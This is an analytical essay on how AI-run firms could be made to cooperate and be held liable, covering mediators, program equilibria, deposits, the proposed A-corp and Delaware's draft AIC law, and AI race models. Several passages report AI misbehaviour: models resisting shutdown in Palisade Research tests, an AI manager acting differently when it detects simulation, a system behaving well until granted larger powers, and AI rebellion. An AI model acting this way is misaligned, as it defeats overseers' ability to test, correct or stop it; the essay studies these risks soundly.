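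In the precaution game, the mediator could comply for all five firms if they all delegate, and otherwise defect for those that did. If all five delegate, each gets 2. If one withdraws, the mediator defects for the other four, and the firm that withdrew gets 0 by defecting or −2 by complying, so withdrawing lowers its payoff by at least 2. A firm that delegates when others don't loses nothing, because the mediator defects for it, as the firm would have done anyway.

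Groups can't gain by leaving together. Even if four firms left and all complied, each would get only 1. Monderer and Tennenholtz call an arrangement with this property a strong mediated equilibrium, which is close to stability in the full sense.

Unlike a fine of 2.5, a mediator can also solve the other versions of the precaution game. In the stag hunt, the same rule ensures that no firm pays for a precaution that fails because another firm defected. In chicken, the mediator can pick one firm at random to do the work if all five delegate, which gives each firm 4.4 on average. If a firm withdrew, the mediator would do nothing, so that firm would have to do the work itself and would get 2.

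However, the mediator must be unable to break its rule. Once one firm has withdrawn, the remaining four would each get 1 if the mediator complied for them and 0 if it followed the rule, so they would want it to comply. If the fifth firm expected this, it would withdraw and get 4. The rule also punishes accidents. If each firm forgets to delegate 2% of the time, all five delegate in only about 90% of months, and in the rest no firm takes the precaution. The mediator could soften the rule a little by complying for the remaining firms with some probability *q* when exactly four delegate. A firm that withdrew on purpose would then get 4*q* on average, which is no better than delegating as long as *q* is at most 1/2.

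A mediator also needs control over whatever it makes decisions about. If it decided on a security precaution, it would have to administer part of each firm's system, and an intruder who broke into the mediator might then reach all five firms.

### Mediation when owners choose their agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz study an earlier decision, the owners' choice of which AI agents to deploy. They use "mediator" more broadly, to mean any body that changes the owners' options, payments or information. In their main example, two owners send agents to negotiate a contract. Each owner can use a costly model or a cheap one, and owner 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Costly models make the deal more valuable, while the tool helps owner 2 get a larger share. The table lists owner 1's payoff first.

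| | Owner 1: costly | Owner 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 2: costly** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Owner 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Owner 2: costly, with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Owner 2: cheap, with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Owner 1 does better with the cheap model, and owner 2 does better with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other chooses. They each get 3.90, a total of 7.80, although both would do better if they both used costly models and no tool. If a platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table.

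The ban leaves owner 2 slightly worse off, with 3.85 instead of 3.90, so owner 2 would not agree to it without compensation. A mediator of the kind Monderer and Tennenholtz describe could avoid this problem. If both owners delegated, the mediator could toss a coin to decide whether both get costly models or both get cheap ones, without the tool in either case. If only one delegated, the mediator would deploy the agent that owner would have chosen alone. Owner 1 would get about 4.27 and owner 2 about 4.04 by delegating, while either would get 3.90 by withdrawing.

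Madmon and Tennenholtz also show how a mediator can help two owners who need their agents to use the same communication format but prefer different ones. If the formats match, the owner who prefers that format gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they don't match, each owner loses 2. In the equilibrium where the owners choose at random independently, they fail to match about half the time, and their combined payoff averages 1.83. A mediator that tosses a coin and announces the result gives each owner 4 on average. Neither owner gains by ignoring the announcement if the other follows it, so this mediator needs no control over the agents.

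The paper concedes that bans can suppress useful tools, that some markets may correct themselves, and that payments are hard to arrange where no platform charges for anything. Its examples are invented and it reports no experiments, so it supports trying mediators at the design stage but doesn't show how well they would work.

### Programs that read one another

The third possibility is to remove the mediator and let the firms' programs respond to one another directly. In Tennenholtz's 2004 model, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other players' programs and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a set of such programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

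Tennenholtz's simplest program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both firms in the two-firm precaution game submit it, each gets 2. If only one firm submits it, the program defects and the other firm gets at most 0. Tennenholtz extended this idea to prove a folk theorem for a single round of play. For any payoffs the players could produce by acting independently, some program equilibrium gives them those payoffs, provided each player gets at least the minimum the others could force on it.

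The exact-match program is too fragile for practical use. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two groups could write slightly different versions of it, which would then defect against each other. Even an extra space in one version would cause this. To keep cooperating, a firm could update its software only if its rival made the same change at the same moment.

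### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program checks what the other program will do instead of how it is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study one they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, because a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate can exist only if the opponent does.

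Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. This result is harder to predict, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless chain of proofs about proofs. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

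Both copies cooperate because of a version of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, if a system can prove "this statement would be true if it had a proof", it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove this from the code alone, so by the theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate. Each copy then finds that proof and cooperates.

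Another program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for a specified proof system, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the two-firm game, that is worth 4 to DUPOC's owner and −2 to CUPOD's. Firms that plan to open their code to one another should therefore make defection the default.

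Critch and colleagues think that human institutions could do something similar. If two firms each cooperate once they know the other will, they could inspect each other's policies and staff and publish the findings in a signed statement predicting that both will cooperate. Both would then cooperate because they believed the statement. The statement would not be a contract, since nobody would enforce it. Under such a policy, a firm whose code or procedures are too tangled to analyse gets no cooperation, even if it means well.

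### Copying a simulated move

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates without running its opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs that program and copies the result. The opponent may in turn simulate it, but sooner or later one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another, and the chain ends, after 1/*e* runs on average. Two such programs always cooperate with each other.

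In the two-firm game, an unconditional defector gets 4 when this program cooperates blindly, which happens with probability *e*, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4*e*. Cooperating earns 2, so defecting gains nothing when *e* is at most 1/2. A smaller *e* deters defection more strongly but takes more computing. When *e* is 0.1, a defector averages only 0.4 and a firm using the program loses an average of 0.2 against it, but each decision takes ten runs on average. Mistakes also build up along the chain of runs. If each run wrongly produces a defection 2% of the time, a program with *e* at 0.1 cooperates only about 83% of the time.

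The program responds only to what its opponent does, so it doesn't matter how the opponent's code is written. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the program also cooperates in equilibrium with programs that rely on proofs. Two firms could therefore use different methods and still cooperate.

Extending the design to five firms fails if each program simulates all four rivals and cooperates only if all of them do. A lone defector again gets 4*e*, so *e* must be at most 1/2. But each simulation can start four more, so the process is certain to finish only if *e* is at least 3/4. At *e* = 1/2, a program has about a 54% chance of ever reaching a decision.

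Cooper and colleagues show that simulating one randomly chosen rival is enough in a three-player prisoner's dilemma. In the five-firm game, this limits a lone defector's payoff to 16*e*/(1 + 3*e*), which is at most 2 if *e* is no more than 1/5. The method works because the firms can punish a defector by defecting against everybody. It fails in games where the punishment must target one player, because a simulated defection doesn't show whether the rival started it or was responding to someone else.

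For such games, Cooper and colleagues let all the programs share a sequence of random numbers, which they use to coordinate when the simulations stop. Each program can then simulate every rival and still finish, and nearly all of Tennenholtz's equilibria become possible again. Without shared random numbers, some of these equilibria are impossible, though not in games like the precaution game, where each firm's choice adds a fixed amount to every other firm's payoff.

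### From short programs to AI managers

These programs are a few lines long, whereas an AI manager is a neural network with billions of numerical weights. Nobody can yet work out its decisions by inspecting the weights, and Cooper and colleagues say that proving anything about the output of such a network may be impossible. A rival could simulate the manager without understanding the network, but it would need a copy of the weights, which a firm that rents its model from a developer doesn't have. The rival would also need the manager's instructions, memory and incoming data to reproduce its decisions.

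Partial access to another firm's program may do nothing to support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the equilibria in which neither randomises have the same outcomes as in the original game, so both firms would defect in the two-firm game. They give the example of testing a program on sample inputs, which deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish tests from real use. An AI manager that recognised a simulation could comply in it and defect on the actual network.

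Another experiment varied how much eight short programs could learn about one another in a prisoner's dilemma. More information generally allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also produced more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread, except in narrow ranges where the programs knew little. With full information, every sampled population ended in full cooperation. But the researchers chose the eight programs, including DUPOC, so the result doesn't show which programs competing owners would write.

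The code a firm publishes must also be the code it runs. A firm could publish a cooperative program and use another, or its owner could overrule the program at the last moment. To prevent this, a host that all the firms trust could run the programs and carry out their decisions, though the host would then effectively be a mediator. It may be more practical to have a short, readable program, rather than the AI manager, control only the decision about the precaution. The firms would then have to verify only that program and its control over the system.

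Even perfect transparency leaves many equilibria. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, because neither owner gains by changing its program alone. Commitments can also serve as threats. Suppose firm A publishes a program that complies 60% of the time if firm B's program always complies, and never complies otherwise. If B accepts, A gets 2.8 and B gets 0.4. If B refuses, both get 0, so B is better off accepting. If both firms publish such programs at the same time, neither program meets the other's condition and both firms get 0, as when two owners choose stubborn negotiators. A network could reduce this danger by publishing a standard program that treats all firms equally before any firm writes its own.

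### What each method needs from outside

The methods differ mainly in what an outside party must provide. The table compares them in the five-firm precaution game, with a charge of 2.5 for the contract, the strict rule for the mediator, and programs that copy one random rival with *e* = 0.1. In the error row, each firm has a 2% chance of forgetting to comply or delegate, and each program run has a 2% chance of going wrong.

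| | Contract | Mediator | Readable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed from outside** | Someone to detect a default and collect the charge | A mediator that keeps to its rule | Proof that the code shown is the code run |
| **What a firm gives up** | Money, if it defaults | Control over the precaution | Secrecy about how it decides |
| **Payoff to a lone defector (2 for complying)** | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
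| **Precautions taken despite errors** | 98% | 90% | 83% |

Contracts handle mistakes best, because a firm that makes one pays the charge and the others keep cooperating. They suit firms that have assets and share a legal system. These firms could rely less on courts if each deposited 2.5 with an escrow agent, but they would still need an inspector whose findings they accept.

A mediator makes more sense where some party already has access to the firms' systems. For example, the operator of a payment network may be able to install a security update for every member at once. Such a mediator doesn't need the power to collect fines, so it could bind even a firm with no assets. Readable code would be most useful where the parties trust neither a court nor a mediator, but today it is practical only for decisions simple enough for a short program to make.

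## Making an AI-run firm answerable for what it does

The contract between the five firms works only if somebody can collect the charge from a firm that defaults. That firm must be possible to find, still exist, and have the money to pay. Reputation depends on much the same conditions, because a bad record doesn't hurt a firm that has closed. Most established companies run by people meet these conditions, since they have an address, assets, and managers who want to avoid court. An AI-run firm may have only a rented model, a small bank balance, and an owner that nobody can trace to a person. The copy of the model that made a decision may also have stopped running minutes later.

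### How much a firm must have to lose

In the precaution game, a firm gains 2 by breaking the agreement. If inspectors catch a breach with probability *p* and fine the firm *F*, the expected fine is *pF*, which deters the firm only if it is at least 2. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must be at least 8.

Suppose the firm has assets of only 5. It can't lose more than that, whatever the fine, so it expects to lose 1.25 and comes out 0.75 ahead by cheating. Raising the fine to 80 makes no difference, because the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full fine. Inspectors could instead catch more breaches. At a catch rate of 0.4, the expected loss would be 2, which matches the gain from cheating. Otherwise, the firm could post a deposit of 8 in advance, with its owner or a lender supplying the missing 3.

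| Assets the firm can lose | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest chance of detection that deters a breach** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The table assumes that the owner takes the gain of 2 out of the firm before the fine arrives. If the gain has to stay in the firm, a firm with 5 has 7 to lose, and a detection rate of about 0.29 is enough. An owner who expects a fine can also withdraw some of the original 5. Taking out 3 leaves the firm with 2, and then detection has to be certain. Limits on withdrawals therefore matter about as much as the initial capital.

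A deposit costs an honest firm little. If capital costs 1% a month, tying up 8 costs 0.08 a month, compared with the 2 that cooperation brings. But the deposit has to grow with the total the firm could gain before anyone stops it. If a fast AI manager could break four such agreements at once, and inspectors would find either all of the breaches or none, the firm could gain 8 and would need a deposit of 32.

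All of this assumes that whoever decides on the breach also minds losing the money. That may not be true when an AI manager decides and a human owner pays.

### Linking an act to a human and to an AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the house, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The agents that probed nearby routers no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

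"Thin identity" here means a link from each act of an AI system to a human who can answer for it. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Establishing this link is difficult partly because anyone who deploys an AI agent risks liability and so has a reason to hide their connection to it. Starting a new copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

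Thick identity means dividing AI systems into separate agents, each with stable and coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent that chose the act. Arbel and colleagues explain why this matters with the example of identical twins. If Anna always gets the blame for Betty's misbehavior and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either prospers, one can take the punishment for both, so the law has to punish them as a single agent.

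Copies of an AI system could be like either pair of twins. In tests by Palisade Research, some models resisted being shut down, and they resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models treat their copies as a continuation of themselves.

They think that thin identity alone isn't enough, because even a careful owner often can't foresee or prevent what an agent will do. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a killing spree, the law may punish the company for ordering or carelessly allowing the killings, but it also needs to be able to punish the employee. The analogy is imperfect because Wal-Mart can't read its employees' memories, rewrite their habits or replace them overnight, whereas the owner of an AI manager can do at least some of this. Penalties on owners should therefore be more effective for AI managers than for human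 staff, although they still fail if the owner has no money or lives beyond the court's reach.

### The Algorithmic Corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, which many American states don't require of limited liability companies. A change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record.

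Each A-corp would have a digital certificate secured by a private cryptographic key. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AI systems. One system might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each signature against a public registry, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. The registry could also list the limits of each permission. Any act with a valid signature would count as the A-corp's own, so the company couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming a rogue subordinate. Investigators could trace the signature from a temporary program back to the company and its human owner.

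The certificate works better for contracts than for accidents. A supplier can ask for a signature before it ships anything, but a pedestrian hit by a drone has no such chance. Arbel and colleagues also say that, without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. Taken literally, that would let a company avoid liability by acting unlawfully without signing, so courts would need a separate rule for harm to strangers.

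Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because some agents will lie about who they are and some trading partners prefer not to know. They would eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check might share the liability. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, health care and driving.

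By default, an A-corp's owners could lose only what they had put in. Arbel and colleagues argue that penalizing owners doesn't deter harm they couldn't have prevented, and that this protection would encourage people to register. Courts could still pursue an owner's other assets if the A-corp had too little capital, mixed its money with the owner's or served as a cover for fraud. Arbel and colleagues would accept more owner liability if experience showed a need for it.

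### Would A-corps develop coherent goals?

Disclosure and signatures supply thin identity. Arbel and colleagues also make the bolder claim that A-corps would supply thick identity without anyone having to work out an AI system's goals. They expect scarce resources and competition to turn each A-corp into an agent with coherent goals.

The argument assumes that AI agents pursue goals and adapt when those goals become harder to reach. Coding agents do try another route when they hit an obstacle, and Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation that lets readers watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. They answer the objection that they treat software as if it had desires and fears by saying that only behaviour matters. A penalty works if it makes the goal harder to reach, whether or not the system feels anything. This is a good answer to the philosophical objection,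 but a practical one remains, because today's AI managers don't pursue goals very steadily. Luna lost track of its own attendance policy, and the agents at HurumoAI generally stopped working when nobody prompted them.

The next premise, which Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, is that an AI manager has a reason to protect the A-corp's assets, because any goal takes resources and an AI system can't run without computing power. But the penalty has to come while the goal still matters. An agent whose only task is to book a flight by Friday loses nothing if a court empties the account months later. An AI system could also look for resources elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer customers they can sue, but a seller that takes payment in advance has little need to sue.

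The assets also ultimately belong to the owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose goals differ from the AI manager's could take all the money as dividends and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead pay the AI manager a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. Without such a salary, a fine matters to the AI manager only to the extent that it shares the owner's goals.

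Arbel and colleagues then argue that an AI manager will give broad powers only to systems that share its goals. They imagine two copies of a model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the first copy holds the key, it might let the second look for a car to the airport, then give it more powers if that goes well. Over time, control would stay with systems whose goals are compatible. This requires an AI manager to judge other systems' goals, and Arbel and colleagues admit that it may not even know its own. Good conduct with small permissions is also weak evidence of how a system would use large ones, because a system that wanted the larger powers would behave well until it got them.

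Arbel and colleagues rely on selection to remove firms whose managers misjudge. An A-corp whose managers work against one another wastes its money, can't pay for computing power and closes, so the survivors tend to be coherent. However, a firm can survive its losses if someone else covers them, and selection comes too late to prevent a single catastrophic accident.

A coherent firm may also cheat in a coordinated way. Suppose an owner sets up 20 companies with capital of 5 each and has them all cheat once. The owner gains 40, then loses 25 when inspectors catch five of the companies, and still comes out 15 ahead. Selection would reward this owner for treating small companies as disposable. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage owners from setting up many A-corps, but in this example the scheme would stay profitable unless each company had to hold at least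 8 in capital.

Another objection is that an AI system might behave well only until it was strong enough to rebel, and that an A-corp would help it become stronger. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can monitor and seize what an A-corp owns. They add that a lawful income makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would defend a legal system they profit from. These replies depend on the courts and their allies remaining stronger than the rebelling AI, as in Salib and Goldstein's model of conflict between humans and AI.

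### Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware has drafted a law for a similar kind of company. In July 2025, Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution telling the state's AI commission to design a framework for testing AI agents (Delaware Governor's Office, *Legislative Advisory #20*, 2025). Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that an AI agent probably couldn't form an ordinary limited liability company, because Delaware's rules assume human involvement, Government Technology reported. A year later, she announced the new entity with John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, a legal-technology company. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented it as a trial under state supervision.

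The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, gives each Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) exactly one owner. Only entities organised in Delaware may apply to the trial, although the general definition of an owner also includes individuals. A committee under the Secretary of State approves applications. A test can last 24 months and the whole trial 30. An AIC may do any lawful business except banking, but it may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity and not an individual. Read literally, an AIC could sell to companies but not to people, so a shop like Andon Market couldn't serve its customers.

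An AI agent would manage the AIC, conduct its business and have to record every action it takes. The law would presume that the AIC knows any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. This would make it much easier for a victim to prove what an AI system knew or intended. The human owner would name a human representative, supply the capital and be able to dissolve the company. If the AIC lost its AI manager, the owner would have to run it until a new one is appointed, within 30 days. The draft lets only the owner file a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights, although the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said that AI agents might file lawsuits, according to Spotlight Delaware.

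The AIC must be able to pay its debts. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and it must hold that amount in cash or something close to cash. The Secretary of State would set the amount, and the draft gives no figure. The AIC can't pay its owner anything that would leave it short of capital. It doesn't have to carry insurance.

If the AIC has adequate capital, the draft generally protects the owner from liability for what the company does. The exceptions are fraud, wilful violations of law, and business that the owner should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft is less clear about what happens when a court orders an AIC to pay more than it has. One section obliges the owner to add capital and lets creditors enforce this, but another says that the owner isn't liable for the AIC's debts merely for being its owner, even "by way of contribution". Suppose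 an AIC has 5 and must pay 8. If the first section prevails, the owner covers the missing 3, and catching a quarter of breaches is enough to deter them. If the second prevails, the owner loses only the 5, and inspectors have to catch 40% of breaches.

The Delaware General Assembly draft gives the state strong powers of supervision. Participants must open their records on request, report harmful incidents and be able to shut the AI agent down. The Secretary of State can order an AIC to dissolve on reasonable suspicion that it is breaking the law or harming residents. An AIC must tell each counterparty who owns it, that the law limits the owner's liability, and where to complain. In return, the committee can exempt participants from other state laws, though not from criminal or consumer protection law. Nobody can appeal the committee's decisions in court.

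The public would see much less. Records that the state obtains from participants would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the only report the state must publish could come six months after the last test. Other firms therefore couldn't look up an AIC's past conduct, so reputation would do little to make up for weak penalties. Some claims against a dissolved AIC also stay open for three years after it publishes a notice, but the owner has to keep its records for only two years after leaving the trial.

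### How the AIC compares with the A-corp

The AIC has firmer capital rules than the A-corp but a weaker link to a human. Its owner's name appears in a public filing, but the owner can be another Delaware company, and Delaware doesn't require limited liability companies to name their owners when they form. So a victim might trace a harm to a company and its representative without learning who profits. The log of the AI manager's actions resembles the A-corp's audit trail, but the draft doesn't require a certificate that a stranger could check on the spot. It also doesn't try to establish thick identity, since the owner can retrain or replace the AI manager without ending the company.

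A-corps would eventually be compulsory, but AICs are voluntary, so AICs may attract the owners who most want protection from liability. State Representative Frank Burns fears that the liability shield will "encourage riskier models to be used", according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Andrew Baker, a law professor, told the Financial Times that he expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. The shield could be harmless or far too generous, depending largely on the minimum capital required.

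James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October 2026. He was concerned that the proposal could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors" from responsibility for reckless acts, and he asked for all of the state's documents on it by 9 November. Delaware Public Media reported that Meyer remarked on how close the letter came to an election and said the state would wait for the politics to calm down. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*, the letter may mean that Congress is considering limits on what states can do about AI, and legislators will probably take up the bill in 2027. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the legislature (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

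### When a firm copies its agent or splits in two

Registration doesn't settle who owes what after a firm copies its AI manager. In an A-corp, a copy that works inside the company creates no new legal party, because anything it signs counts as the company's act. A copy that leaves needs a company and assets of its own. The Delaware draft has no rule on copies.

Gurney and Morstatter simulated three ways of treating a copy. Under one of them, the licensing arrangement, the temporary program does the work and is also responsible for it. This is likely to produce a judgment-proof firm, one that can't pay damages, because the program has no money and disappears after the task. The provider has money but no duty to do the work, so a designer who used this arrangement would have to return that duty to the provider.

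The simulation doesn't show how any of the three arrangements handles failure. Every task succeeded, so nobody had to answer for a broken promise. The original providers also started with empty accounts, so it made no difference that successor copies inherited commitments but no money. Gurney and Morstatter leave open when a copy should inherit liabilities or a reputation.

The deterrence calculation gives part of the answer. Suppose a firm has exactly the 8 needed to deter it from cheating, and it splits into two firms with 4 each. If each is liable only for its own breaches, a breach risks 4, the expected loss falls to 1, and both firms will cheat. If each must also pay what the other can't, a breach again risks 8. That is enough to deter cheating if one owner, or one AI system with a single goal, decides for both firms. But if each AI manager protects only its own firm's money, the firm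 that cheats still risks only 4. The other firm expects to lose 1 from a breach that brings it nothing, so it has a reason to monitor the first.

A designer could therefore assign duties according to which firm holds the money. A copy that works for the same firm adds no new party, and the firm owes everything the copy promises. A copy that leaves to run a new firm should pay a deposit of 8, and the original firm should cover any shortfall until the copy has paid in full. For debts from before the split, each firm should be liable at least up to the value of the assets it received. Otherwise, a firm that expected a fine could avoid it by moving its money to a copy. Both firms should also keep the original's record, so that splitting does not clear it.

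### Who should pay

A designer can make the firm, its owner, the AI developer or an insurer pay for a breach. The table compares these four options when the firm has assets of 5, the fine is 8 and the detection rate is 1/4. The firm and its owner gain 2 from a breach, so they must expect to lose at least 2 to be deterred.

| Who pays the fine | Expected loss to the firm and its owner |
|---|---|
| **The firm, from its assets of 5** | 1.25 |
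| **The firm, from a deposit of 8** | 2 |
| **The firm, then its owner** | 2 |
| **The developer** | 0 |
| **An insurer with the same premium for every firm** | 0 |
| **An insurer that charges a cheat 2 more** | 2 |

Making the firm pay is the simplest rule and the one most likely to influence an AI manager that tries to protect the firm's balance. But because it requires firms to have capital, it can keep out small honest firms, just as a high entry fee can.

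Owner liability removes the advantage of running many small companies, because the owner pays whatever the companies can't. It also gives the owner a reason to choose a reliable model and write careful instructions. Arbel and colleagues object that owners can't prevent everything, but this objection matters less when penalties are modest. If an AI manager accidentally misses the precaution 2% of the time, its owner expects to pay 0.04 a month in fines. The objection is much stronger for rare disasters, where an owner could lose everything over a decision it never saw. Owners may try to avoid liability by putting a poor company between themselves and the firm, so the liability has to reach the people behind that company.

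Developer liability makes sense when the fault is in the model. Suppose a flaw causes 100 firms to skip the precaution, and correcting it would cost 50. Each firm expects to lose at most 2 in fines, so no firm would pay for the correction by itself. A developer that owed all the fines would expect to lose 200, so it would correct the flaw. But if the developer paid the fines for every breach, an owner could gain 2 by telling its AI manager to skip the precaution. Arbel and colleagues would hold developers responsible for harmful systems they create negligently or on purpose, which leaves owners responsible for their own instructions.

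Compulsory insurance is the best of the four at compensating victims. If an intruder stole 100 from a network's customers, a deposit of 8 would cover little of their loss. But insurance can weaken deterrence. A firm that pays the same premium whether or not it complies loses nothing by cheating, whereas without insurance it would risk 1.25. To deter cheating, the insurer has to inspect the firms it covers and charge those that cheat at least 2 more.

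Insurers may also refuse to sell such policies. If each of 1,000 firms has an independent 1% chance of an accident in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If the firms all use one model and fail together, it can expect 1,000 claims in one year out of a hundred and none in the others. RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?* reports that by mid-2026 American insurers had 2,369 filings in force that excluded generative AI from cover, but that figure is hard to verify. If no insurer will sell a policy, a law requiring insurance in effect bans AI-run firms.

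A designer could combine these rules by taking a deposit from the firm to cover ordinary breaches and charging the owner for any shortfall. The developer would pay for flaws that appear across many firms, and insurance would cover large losses to outsiders. The owner's share should stay uninsured, since an owner that could insure it for a flat premium would again gain 2 by cheating.

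## Agreements between rival AI developers and between states

Fines, deposits and owner liability all rely on a court that can take money, and no court can take money from the United States or China against its will. Rival AI developers in the same country are subject to its courts, but courts can enforce only existing rules, and developers' promises about how fast they will build have so far been voluntary.

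### A race in which only the winner's safety matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

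A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if this value is 1 or more.

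Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. With µ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
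| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely, and so does enmity between them, except in the two-team race that was already safe. Surprisingly, knowing where teams stand in the race also adds to the danger. A team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team without this knowledge chooses its precautions for the average case.

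Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When µ is 10, enmity is 1 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to windfall clauses, which are firms' promises to share very large profits. If such a promise halved enmity among five teams that know nothing about one another's capability, the risk in the table would fall from 60% to 20%. But each team in the model chooses its safety once and can't react to what the others do, so the model can't represent an agreement that the teams enforce by watching one another.

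### Racing when rivals can watch and respond

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Disaster can happen only while the leading firm is still advancing, and it ends both firms' profits. Each firm compares the chance of disaster in the next month with the percentage that a month's progress would add to its profits if its rival stood still. If progress adds 3% and the risk is 2%, the firm keeps advancing whatever its rival does. Once the risk is above 3%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, no equilibrium takes them past the point where the risk exceeds the gain.

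The same race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma while the risk is low and something closer to a stag hunt once the risk is high. In the later stage, if a firm takes a long time to learn that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust also matters, because each firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. Both firms always race to disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to do so when it is high.

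Faster detection can also do harm when trust between rivals is moderate, because a firm that will quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait and stop second. A pact could reduce this temptation by setting one date for both to stop.

This qualifies the earlier warning about information. Knowing a rival's capability is dangerous when a team is choosing how much safety to give up, but knowing whether a rival has stopped lets both stop. Unfortunately, an inspector who can see whether a lab has stopped can probably also see how far it has got.

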